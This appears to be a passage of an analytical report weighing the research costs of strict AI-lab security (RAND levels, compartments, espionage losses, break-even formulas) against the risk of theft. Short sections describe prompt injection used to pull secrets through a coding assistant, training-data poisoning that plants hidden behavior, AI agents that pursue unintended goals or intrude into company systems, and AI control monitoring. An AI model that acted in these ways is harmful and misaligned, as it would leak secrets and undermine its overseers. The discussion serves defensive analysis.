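ISL4 is meant to stop most operations by foreign intelligence agencies. Computers that run the most sensitive work have no physical connection to the internet, and secure buildings have no Wi-Fi. Employees leave their phones outside and may be searched on the way out. They need approval for foreign travel and must tell the company about relationships that someone could use to pressure them. A security team compares their travel, meetings and messages with their normal behavior. Employees can work remotely only from a few approved offices.

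Some of these measures could interfere with research in less obvious ways. In a *canary trap*, for example, a company gives different people slightly different versions of a secret, so that a leaked copy reveals who leaked it. RAND's examples include altered training recipes and settings. A researcher who builds on an altered recipe may get worse results or fail to reproduce a colleague's. The company could avoid this by changing only details that don't matter, but it is often hard to know in advance which details those are.

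Another requirement is that people with powerful access take vacations and rotate jobs, so that a replacement can notice anything suspicious. This helps catch a malicious insider, but it also gives more people the same access. If each person has a 0.5 percent chance of being malicious, rotating a job among four people raises the chance that at least one of them is from 0.5 to about 2 percent.

ISL4 also forbids AI coding assistants that send data to an outside company. This would be a serious loss for most software firms. A leading AI lab may lose little besides the use of competitors' models, because it can run its own model on its own isolated computers. A small company that rents its assistants from a larger one would lose much more.

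Isolation also makes less efficient use of computing power. ISL4 calls for sensitive compartments to share as few databases, file systems and services as possible. Suppose this extends to the computers that run experiments, and that each of ten teams normally uses 100 of them but sometimes needs 200. Ten separate clusters would need 2,000 computers in total to cover every peak. One shared cluster could cover them with far fewer, since the teams would rarely all peak at once. With separate clusters, the lab must either buy the extra computers or let some experiments wait.

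At ISL5, researchers can discuss protected insights only inside approved areas. The company may house researchers on site, and may forbid some travel entirely. Only people with a national security clearance, or an equivalent check, can see the most valuable insights, a rule that would exclude most foreign staff. These rules have no exceptions, even when a system has failed and the person who could fix it is elsewhere.

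The most awkward rule for research bars anyone in a top compartment from belonging to another one at the same time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this "particularly challenging" because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields. For example, a new way of choosing data may work only with a particular training method, so somebody has to try the two together. RAND allows one group of people to cover a few closely related compartments. This would help, but each exception gives an insider more to steal.

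Los Alamos had a guarded fence but let its scientists talk freely inside it. ISL5 would require a guarded perimeter and also restrict what staff could share with each other inside it. The success of Los Alamos is therefore weak evidence of how well a lab could work at ISL5.

### Protecting only part of a lab

A lab doesn't have to put all its work under the strictest rules. RAND's levels apply to whichever insights a company chooses to protect, and the company can choose a different level for its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that guards its weights at the fourth level but its insights only at the second. That would protect the file a thief could use most easily, without restricting most conversations.

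The average loss may then be small. If ISL4 slowed research by 20 percent but applied to only a tenth of the staff, the lab would lose about 2 percent of its research, provided the other teams could carry on as before. If every other team had to wait for results from that tenth, the whole lab could slow by up to 20 percent. Many teams are likely to need the most valuable insights, so the loss may be closer to 20 percent than to 2.

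A lab can also prepare for strict rules without imposing them yet. Secure buildings, vetting systems and reliable suppliers can take years to arrange, and RAND advises companies that might need them to start early. Until the rules take effect, the lab pays for construction and staff, but its researchers can talk as freely as before. Security specialists have begun drafting requirements for the highest security level, starting with those that take longest to prepare for, and are trying to keep AI research productive under them. Nobody can be sure that researchers would be productive under these requirements until a lab tries them.

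### The experts RAND consulted

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based the levels partly on the judgment of 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

Before the workshop, the experts filled in worksheets about which attackers could carry out which attacks, and how well various measures would work. RAND combined their yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5, then compared the strength of the attackers with that of the defenses. A large gap meant that a level was either too weak or stricter than necessary.

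This method is reasonable for deciding what would stop a thief but poorly suited to finding out how much the measures would slow research, which was not one of the exercise's two stated aims. The researchers noted comments about the effort and expense of particular measures but didn't ask for estimates of lost time.

The choice of experts also matters. Four were security engineers, four were security leaders, three specialized in spying through people, and three specialized in hardware security. Only one specialized in AI research and one in AI safety, so the people who would work under these rules had very little say in how burdensome the rules sounded. The Defense Science Board's 1970 task force had the opposite imbalance. Its members all came from science and engineering, and it was much more critical of secrecy.

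The experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2, and about the importance of compartments and vetting staff. They disagreed about physical protection such as soundproof rooms and radio shielding. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it was worth the money, while most of those with an intelligence background considered it essential against foreign states.

They also disagreed strongly about measures that would hurt productivity. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict security would slow work, but they differed on whether the benefits would justify the lost productivity at a particular organization.

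Such a dispute is hard to resolve without numbers. One expert may expect ISL4 to slow a lab by 10 percent and another by 40 percent, and both will call the slowdown large. They may also agree on the slowdown but disagree about how likely a theft is. RAND leaves both questions to the companies, since its framework estimates neither the slowdown nor the damage from a theft.

Another limitation is that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their report on July 20, 2026, 14 months after the workshop. In that time, AI systems took over a growing share of research, which affects several of the costs the experts debated.

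### When AI does the research

If AI systems do most of the research, fewer people need to know the details. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers who can all see everything, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it all. The lab is almost certain to lose its secrets. If 50 people can direct AI systems that do the same work, and the others lose access, the chance falls to 22 percent. Dividing the 1,000 researchers into 20 sealed teams of 50 would also reduce the expected share of secrets leaked to 22 percent, but researchers couldn't talk to anyone outside their own team, whereas the 50 people directing AI systems could all talk to each other.

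The lab would lose whatever the other 950 people might have contributed. That loss shrinks as AI systems get better, since they can supply more of the missing ideas. It may still be large if people are better than AI systems at noticing when a line of research is mistaken.

Waiting for permission takes up a larger share of a project's time when AI systems speed up the rest of the work. Suppose a project takes nine days of work and one day of waiting for permission to see another team's results, so waiting is a tenth of the total. If AI systems cut the work to one day and the approval still takes a day, waiting is half of the total.

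A lab that wants to keep its compartments without slowing down must therefore also speed up approvals. It could let software approve routine requests, but then the compartments are only as secure as that software.

AI assistants can also leak secrets between compartments by accident. Companies often let a coding assistant search all their code because this improves its suggestions. Anyone who uses the assistant may then get answers that draw on files they aren't allowed to open.

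Attackers can exploit this. In 2025, researchers cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues showed how an outsider could extract code and passwords from private projects through GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used assistant. They used *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read.

A company can limit the assistant to searching only what its user may open, but an assistant trained on restricted material may still reproduce it without searching. RAND therefore recommends that, from ISL2 upward, companies review any use of sensitive insights as training data and keep the resulting models within the same security boundary. A lab with ten compartments might then need ten differently trained assistants.

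Assistants confined to one team's files are also less useful. If four-fifths of the information the team needs is in those files, the assistant misses the other fifth. It may help the team repeat an experiment that already failed in another compartment. People in separate compartments also repeat each other's failed experiments, but a person has time for only a few, while a team with AI systems may run hundreds.

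A lab could instead let one AI system read everything and tell each team only what it may know. Chen would ask her question and get a safe summary within seconds, without needing help from four people. This might remove much of the delay that compartments cause. But the system would be the obvious target for a thief, because it would have the same access as the director in the earlier example of ten sealed teams. Someone could also ask it many harmless-looking questions and piece the recipe together from the answers.

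AI systems may become insiders themselves. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists AI agents that pursue goals their developers never intended among the possible attackers, along with foreign states, human insiders and terrorists. It focuses mainly on attackers who secretly change how a model behaves, for instance by placing harmful text where a developer will collect training data. It cites Anthropic research in which 250 harmful documents were enough to plant hidden behavior in models of very different sizes.

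Compartments are less effective against this threat, because a lab is likely to use copies of one model everywhere. Suppose the ten sealed teams each use a copy of the same model, and there is a 0.5 percent chance that an attacker has tampered with that model. If the model has been tampered with, all ten copies may leak at once, even if each is confined to its own team. The shared model therefore adds as much risk as a director with full access and a 0.5 percent chance of being an insider.

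Copies that are cut off from the internet need a human accomplice to send anything out, so the isolated networks at ISL4 are more valuable than they would be against people alone. Banerjee and Aarne also describe *AI control*, in which a lab assumes it can never be sure a model is safe, so it monitors the model and blocks harmful actions as they happen. A lab can record everything an AI system reads and writes, but watching employees that closely would probably make them less loyal.

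### The NSA's reported request

A recent example of strict limits at AI labs concerns cryptography, the mathematics that protects online banking and private messages. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

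The day before, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) had summarized a New York Times story. According to people familiar with the matter, the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency, had asked both companies to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

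Restricting a secret to a small team is sensible because the team is less likely to include someone who would leak it. The restriction might also do less harm than it would have a few years ago, since five people with powerful AI systems may achieve much more than five mathematicians could have then. A complete pause would stop the small team's work too.

Accounts differ on what the labs did.

- Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request, as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports. Google's work had come to a standstill in November. One of the sources dated Anthropic's pause to October.
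- VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, agrees that the government asked the labs to pause but adds, "It's unclear if all did."
- The joint statement announced no pause. It defends testing what models can do in cryptography as best practice, because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.
- On December 8, Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the NSA was pushing back on the stories about a request to pause.

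The timing is also uncertain. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) dates the order to the first week of December, just before the NSA publicly warned about weak encryption. That date can't be right if the order is why Anthropic stopped in October. Faisal writes that the request came weeks earlier, which fits better. The evidence for Google's pause is thinner than for the other two labs, since nobody had reported it before Reuters did, according to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026).

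Some of these accounts may be compatible. A lab could stop looking for new weaknesses and still test its models before releasing them, and the NSA may not regard a narrow request about code-breaking as slowing AI. Both companies have confirmed that they added new limits to keep people from using their models to find flaws in cryptography. Neither has said publicly what its own researchers are no longer allowed to do.

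The NSA is also considering permanent rules, according to the Reuters story. People in the AI industry might need a government security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography, and the agency would see important findings first. It has shown its proposals to the companies. Reuters could not find out whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

Governments often require clearances for their own secret projects but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. AI labs employ experts from all over the world, and if the labs required clearances, non-Americans would need exemptions or have to give up the work. One source warned that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research. The lab would then have to replace the people who understood the problem best, and the replacements could not ask them about it.

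OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. The security expert Christopher Soghoian thought the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. The joint statement partly supports his argument, since two companies made such discoveries separately, but it doesn't specify whether they found the same weaknesses. Even if others eventually find these weaknesses, a delay of a few months could be useful. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to safer cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

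One source told Reuters that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and pointed out that, by some estimates, Chinese AI models were only 90 days behind American ones. We can't conclude from these figures that the pause used up about two-thirds of the lead, because the 90 days refer to the general ability of AI models and the pause affected only cryptography. Anthropic could continue its other research, and may have moved the affected researchers and computers to it. To work out the pause's real effect, we would need to know how far ahead Anthropic was in cryptography and what those researchers did instead.

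## Do the costs exceed the losses from theft?

Strict security can lose an AI lab more of its lead than it saves, even when theft is likely. A lab that leads its rivals by six months should accept a slowdown of up to 15 percent to protect itself under one set of plausible assumptions, but less than 4 percent under another. The acceptable slowdown depends mainly on how much of the lead a thief could take and how far security would reduce the chance of theft. National estimates of the cost of theft are little help in estimating either.

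### Where the 1 to 3 percent figure comes from

The best-known estimate is that trade secret theft costs advanced economies 1 to 3 percent of GDP. It comes from a February 2014 report by the consulting firm PwC and CREATe, a nonprofit that helps companies protect their secrets. Passman, CREATe's chief executive, presented it to a US Senate subcommittee in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft* (2014). Searle repeats the figure as an industry estimate but warns that the evidence on trade secrets is weak.

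CREATe and PwC argued that trade secret theft resembles other things that are hard to measure, and used estimates of those as a guide. They did not count thefts or add up victims' losses.

| What they compared it with | Estimated size as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Fraud by employees, worldwide | 5% |
| Illegal money flows out of 55 developing countries | 3.7% |
| US tax evasion | 3.25% |
| Corruption, worldwide | 2.9% |
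| US spending on research and development | 2.7% |
| Black markets, worldwide | 2.5% |
| Illegal drugs in the US | 1.4% |
| Software piracy, worldwide | 0.1% |

They wrote that most of these measures fall between 1 and 3 percent. Only four of the eight do, and one of those is research spending, which is legal. The economist Stephen Roach, quoted in *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, thought it took "a rather large leap of faith" to get from such data to a figure for stolen intellectual property.

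For the United States, the range means losses of $180 billion to $540 billion a year. *Trade Secrets*, a detailed critique of the method, notes that American courts award victims only about $100 million a year, and argues that companies probably wouldn't let more than 99.9 percent of their losses pass without legal action. Some companies never discover the theft or can't sue a thief abroad, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

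The critique proposes shoplifting as a better comparison, because shops, like owners of secrets, guard their more valuable goods more carefully. American retailers lose about 1.62 percent of their stock to theft and fraud. American companies earned $128.75 billion in 2019 by licensing intellectual property abroad, and 1.62 percent of that is about $2 billion, or 0.01 percent of GDP. This estimate covers only theft across borders, but it is one hundredth of the low end of the other range. It also rests on an analogy, and licensing income leaves out secrets that a company would never license, which probably include an AI lab's best training methods.

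A company can't work out how much security to buy from a national figure, even a correct one, and CREATe and PwC call their own figure "less relevant to individual companies". Suppose theft costs an economy of 1,000 equal firms 2 percent of its output. Every firm may be losing 2 percent, or 20 firms may be losing everything. A firm needs to know how much it would lose in a theft and how much a particular measure would lower the chance of one, since even a large potential loss doesn't justify a measure that stops nobody.

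### What happens to companies that lose secrets

*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) offers better evidence about individual companies. Kao and Tadepalli collected 164 publicly known cases of attempted espionage against American firms, most of them to benefit China, and found that 126 of the attempts succeeded. They then compared publicly traded victims with other firms in the same industries and found that the victims' revenue and research spending fell by about 40 percent within five years.

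Firms that caught the spy in time did not decline, which suggests that the thefts caused the decline at other firms, rather than spies choosing firms that were already about to decline. This comparison is more convincing for revenue than for research spending, where the difference between successful and failed attempts was too uncertain to establish.

The typical theft probably does much less harm than the known cases. A company that suddenly loses customers to a copy of its product has good reason to investigate, so the most damaging thefts are the most likely to be discovered. Even among the known cases, the loss of revenue was entirely in the half where victims claimed the highest damages.

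The losses were also largest in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli attribute this to secrets in fast-moving industries soon becoming obsolete, so that a thief takes less of lasting value. If so, an AI lab should lose less from a single theft than a paint company.

Victims did not become more secretive in any way that Kao and Tadepalli could measure. They filed at least as many patents per dollar of research as before, and were no less likely to file them with inventors in China. They may have judged that openness was worth the risk, or that their patents revealed little. Patent records can't show whether the victims restricted what their own teams could share with each other.

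### Why a thief's gain is not the victim's loss

The most detailed evidence on what a thief gains comes from East Germany. The Stasi, its security ministry, kept a database of all 189,725 items its informants abroad sent home from 1970 to 1989, with their dates, sources and keywords. The database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it to test whether East German industries caught up with West German ones faster after receiving more stolen information. They measured *total factor productivity*, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labor and machinery.

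Glitz and Meyersson found that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War without the espionage. For example, if East German productivity was about 35 percent of the West German level, it would have been about 30 percent without the espionage. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, since an earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), implied a figure of only about 6 percent.

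The Stasi may have sent its spies to industries that were going to catch up anyway. In the 2017 version, Glitz and Meyersson dealt with this by using only changes in the flow of information that the Stasi probably hadn't planned, such as when a productive informant stopped reporting. The estimated effect became larger.

The Stasi graded many of the stolen items for quality and gave only 2.8 percent of those the top mark, but these had by far the largest effect on productivity. Industries that received more stolen information also applied for fewer patents afterwards, so theft partly replaced East Germany's own research. In computers and electronics, the Stasi's favorite target, East Germany would have fallen behind much faster without espionage, but it still fell further behind, so stealing a rival's methods does not necessarily erase the rival's lead.

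East German industrial espionage did not measurably reduce West German productivity. The two countries' firms sold mostly to different customers, so an East German factory could copy a machine without taking business from the company that invented it. Putting a price on East Germany's gain and counting it as West Germany's loss would therefore greatly exaggerate the loss. Glitz and Meyersson point out that the result could differ for firms that compete in the same market.

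When thief and victim do compete, the victim can lose much more than the thief gains. In the earlier example of a firm that earned $10 million from a secret process, a thief in a very competitive market gained $1 million and cost the firm $9 million, because the two undercut each other's prices. Kao and Tadepalli found something similar for whole industries. American exports fell by 60 percent over a decade in industries that spies had targeted, while Chinese exports had no net gain.

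### How much slowdown is worth accepting

An AI lab in a race can measure the losses from both theft and security in months of lead, so it doesn't have to price its secrets. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab is six months ahead, a theft would wipe out its whole lead, and strict security would cut the chance of a theft from 40 to 10 percent a year. Security then saves an average of 0.3 × 6, or 1.8, months of lead a year. If rivals keep working at full speed, the lab breaks even when security slows its work by 15 percent, because it then also loses 0.15 × 12, or 1.8, months a year.

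The general formula is

break-even slowdown = (fall in the yearly chance of theft × share of the lead that a theft would take × lead in months) / 12.

If a theft would take only a quarter of the lead, security saves 0.45 months a year and the break-even slowdown is 3.75 percent. These figures assume the theft happens at the start of the year. A theft at the end would wipe out a lead that the slowdown had already shortened, so the lab could accept a slowdown of 16.7 percent instead of 15.

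The next table starts from a case in between, where a theft would erase half of a six-month lead and security lowers the yearly chance of theft by 30 percentage points. The break-even slowdown in that case is 7.5 percent. Each row changes only one input.

| Input | Low value | Break-even | High value | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over rivals | 3 months | 3.75% | 12 months | 15% |
| Share of the lead a theft would take | One tenth | 1.5% | All of it | 15% |
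| Fall in the yearly chance of theft | 5 points | 1.25% | 35 points | 8.75% |

Doubling any input doubles the result, so the inputs we know least about matter most. A lab can roughly estimate its lead by comparing its models with its rivals' models. It knows far less about how much of that lead a theft would take or how well its security works, and either could be close to zero.

A high risk of theft doesn't by itself justify strict security. If a determined foreign state would succeed 90 percent of the time against ordinary security and 85 percent against strict security, the strict rules prevent little theft. They might become worthwhile only at the highest of RAND's security levels, where they also slow research most.

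Labs should also calculate the break-even slowdown for each measure separately, because a set of measures can break even overall when one of them slows research more than it is worth. Suppose a theft would take the whole six-month lead. Closer monitoring cuts the yearly chance of theft from 40 to 20 percent and slows research by 1 percent. Adding sealed compartments cuts the chance from 20 to 10 percent and slows research by a further 14 percent. Together, the two measures just break even at a 15 percent slowdown. But monitoring alone would justify a slowdown of 10 percent and the compartments only 5, so the lab should adopt only the monitoring.

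### Stale secrets and repeated thefts

Rivals need time to use what they steal, and the lab keeps working in the meantime. If they need three months to put a stolen method to work, they end up three months behind the lab instead of level with it, and the break-even slowdown drops from 15 percent to 7.5 percent. If they would have found the method themselves within a month, the theft gains them at most a month, and the break-even slowdown drops to 2.5 percent.

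Over several years, the answer depends on whether the lab can rebuild its lead. If it had a head start but is no faster than its rivals, it can lose those six months only once. Its chance of avoiding theft for three years is 0.6^3, or 22 percent, without strict security and 0.9^3, or 73 percent, with it. Strict security therefore saves about three months of lead on average over the three years, and a slowdown of about 9 percent would cancel that gain. The lab should accept a 15 percent slowdown every year only if it is fast enough to open up a new six-month lead each year.

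An insider who stays can pass on each new method as it appears. This hurts a fast lab more than a single break-in would, because the lab may never stay ahead for long. It therefore has good reason to rotate access and monitor transfers, even if it considers most individual secrets too short-lived to protect.

### What rivals can learn without breaking in

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival can collect those outputs through an ordinary customer account, so a lab can't prevent distillation by guarding its own files and conversations. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists distillation, bribery and armed break-ins among the ways to attack AI systems.

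A theft gains rivals less when distillation is easier. Suppose distillation would let them make up four months of a six-month lead soon after the lab releases its model. A theft would then gain them only two more months. Strict rules for researchers would protect only those two months, so the break-even slowdown would fall from 15 to 5 percent.

But a rival that copies a model's answers doesn't necessarily learn how the lab trained it so cheaply, and can't start copying until the model is on sale. Distillation therefore weakens the case for guarding a released model's abilities more than it weakens the case for guarding training methods. A lab that uses its best models internally for months before releasing them still has a lot to lose from theft.

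Labs can make distillation harder by limiting how much each customer can ask, or by looking for accounts that collect answers in bulk. These measures inconvenience customers rather than researchers, so a lab worried about losing its lead might reasonably start with these.

### Recent incidents at AI labs

Two incidents in the fall of 2026 show that AI labs face threats from both insiders and outsiders. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a recording device in one of its San Francisco offices around September 30. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that US authorities charged one of the company's engineers with installing the device to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology. Ifeng reported in November that the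 engineer had pleaded not guilty.

In October the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. They got in through other companies' software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service. Anthropic said that its model weights, source code and customers' conversations were safe, that it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security.

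Even if the weights are secure, an intruder may learn an algorithmic insight from meeting transcripts or chat messages. It is not publicly known whether Cathedral's agents saw anything of the kind.

These incidents make the threat more credible, but we can't tell from them whether the yearly chance of theft is 40 percent or 4 percent. Nobody has shown that a rival obtained a research secret in either incident, and labs have little reason to announce the thefts they know about.

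Searching meeting rooms for microphones and limiting what outside business software can reach take almost no time from researchers. Compartments might also reduce what an intruder or a hidden microphone could pick up, but they would hinder research much more. They are therefore best judged against the chance of theft that remains after a lab has taken the simpler steps.

### Harm to everyone else

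A lab that protects only its own lead may buy too little security, because part of the harm falls on other people. Criminals could use stolen weights for cyberattacks. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that tampers with a model to create a flaw it can exploit in a war. The tampering wouldn't affect the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to prevent it.

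Slower research also affects other people, who have to wait longer for new medicines or better software. To include both effects, we can multiply the lab's break-even slowdown by

(1 + h) / (1 + b),

where h is the harm that a theft does to the public, relative to the lab's own loss, and b is the benefit that the public gets from a month of progress, relative to the lab's own gain. Suppose the lab's own break-even slowdown is 3.75 percent, a theft harms the public three times as much as it harms the lab, and the public benefits from progress as much as the lab does. Then h is 3 and b is 1, and the break-even slowdown for society doubles to 7.5 percent. If the theft did the public no harm, it would fall to about 1.9 percent.

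Nobody knows h or b, and both depend on what the thief takes. The theft of a model that can help build weapons is more dangerous to the public than the theft of a method that makes chatbots cheaper to run. This supports much stricter protection for the weights of a dangerous model than for most research.

### Why labs may need to act together

If only one lab adopts strict security, it falls behind its domestic rivals as well as foreign ones. Nevo argues that this discourages American AI companies from protecting themselves, even if all of them would prefer to be more secure.

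A lab's security may achieve little if a thief can get similar methods from another lab. Suppose two American labs with nearly identical methods are both six months ahead of a foreign rival, and a theft from either would erase both leads. Each lab has a 40 percent chance of theft per year, or 10 percent with strict security, and the thefts are independent.

| Labs with strict security | Chance that the rival robs at least one | Lead saved per year | Break-even slowdown |
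|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64% | none | none |
| One | 46% | 1.1 months | 9% |
| Both | 19% | 2.7 months | 22.5% |

A lab acting alone should accept at most a 9 percent slowdown to stay ahead of the foreign rival, and less if it is also competing with the other American lab. If both labs act, each can accept 22.5 percent. The advantage of acting together shrinks as the labs' methods diverge, because stealing from one lab then reveals less about the other.

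### Should governments require strict security?

The best argument for a mandatory rule is that it could give every lab protection that it wants but can't provide alone. It would also make labs take account of harm to the public. The labs' ranking would change less than if one of them acted alone, although a rule wouldn't affect them all equally. A small lab has fewer products over which to spread the cost of a secure building, and a lab with many foreign researchers would lose more from strict vetting.

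The main argument against a rule is that foreign rivals wouldn't have to follow it. If security slowed every American lab by 10 percent, a foreign rival working at their original pace would close a six-month gap in five years without stealing anything. The objection is serious if foreign labs progress mostly through their own research or distillation, because the rule would then slow American labs without taking much away from their rivals.

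A government would also have to write the rule without knowing how much it slows research. A lab can remove its compartments if it finds that they slow its work by 30 percent, but changing a law may take years. To reduce the risk of locking in a harmful rule, the government could set a goal, such as withstanding a test attack by its own hackers, and let labs choose how to meet it. It could also start with measures that hardly affect researchers and require compartments only for a few projects.

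Governments can also help labs without forcing them to adopt strict security. Nevo proposes that the US government develop the necessary tools now, so that labs can adopt them quickly if AI becomes critical to national security. The plan includes government-owned data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. They would cost tens of billions of dollars, but building them wouldn't slow research. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends public investment in security that individual companies can't justify commercially. Nevo co-wrote that paper, so it isn't independent support. The paper also discloses that several of his co-authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs and could profit from the recommendations.

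Some people believe that AI is advancing faster than society can safely handle, and so regard slower progress as a benefit, which makes b negative in the formula. If each month of progress harms the public half as much as it benefits the lab, b is −0.5 and society's break-even slowdown is twice the lab's, even if theft does the public no harm. If progress harms the public more than it benefits the lab, there is no break-even slowdown, and security would be worth having even if it prevented no theft.

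But strict security is a clumsy way to slow AI down. It also slows safety researchers and makes it harder for people outside a project to notice its dangers, as at Oak Ridge. If it slows only one country's labs, less careful developers elsewhere may take the lead. People who want slower progress could take the more direct route of asking for limits on training larger models, and let researchers discuss their work.

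They may still have a good reason to want secrets protected. A lab that is six months ahead can spend some of that time testing a model before releasing it, and is less likely to do so if a rival has just stolen the model. Here too, security helps only if it saves more of the lead than it uses up by slowing the lab's work.
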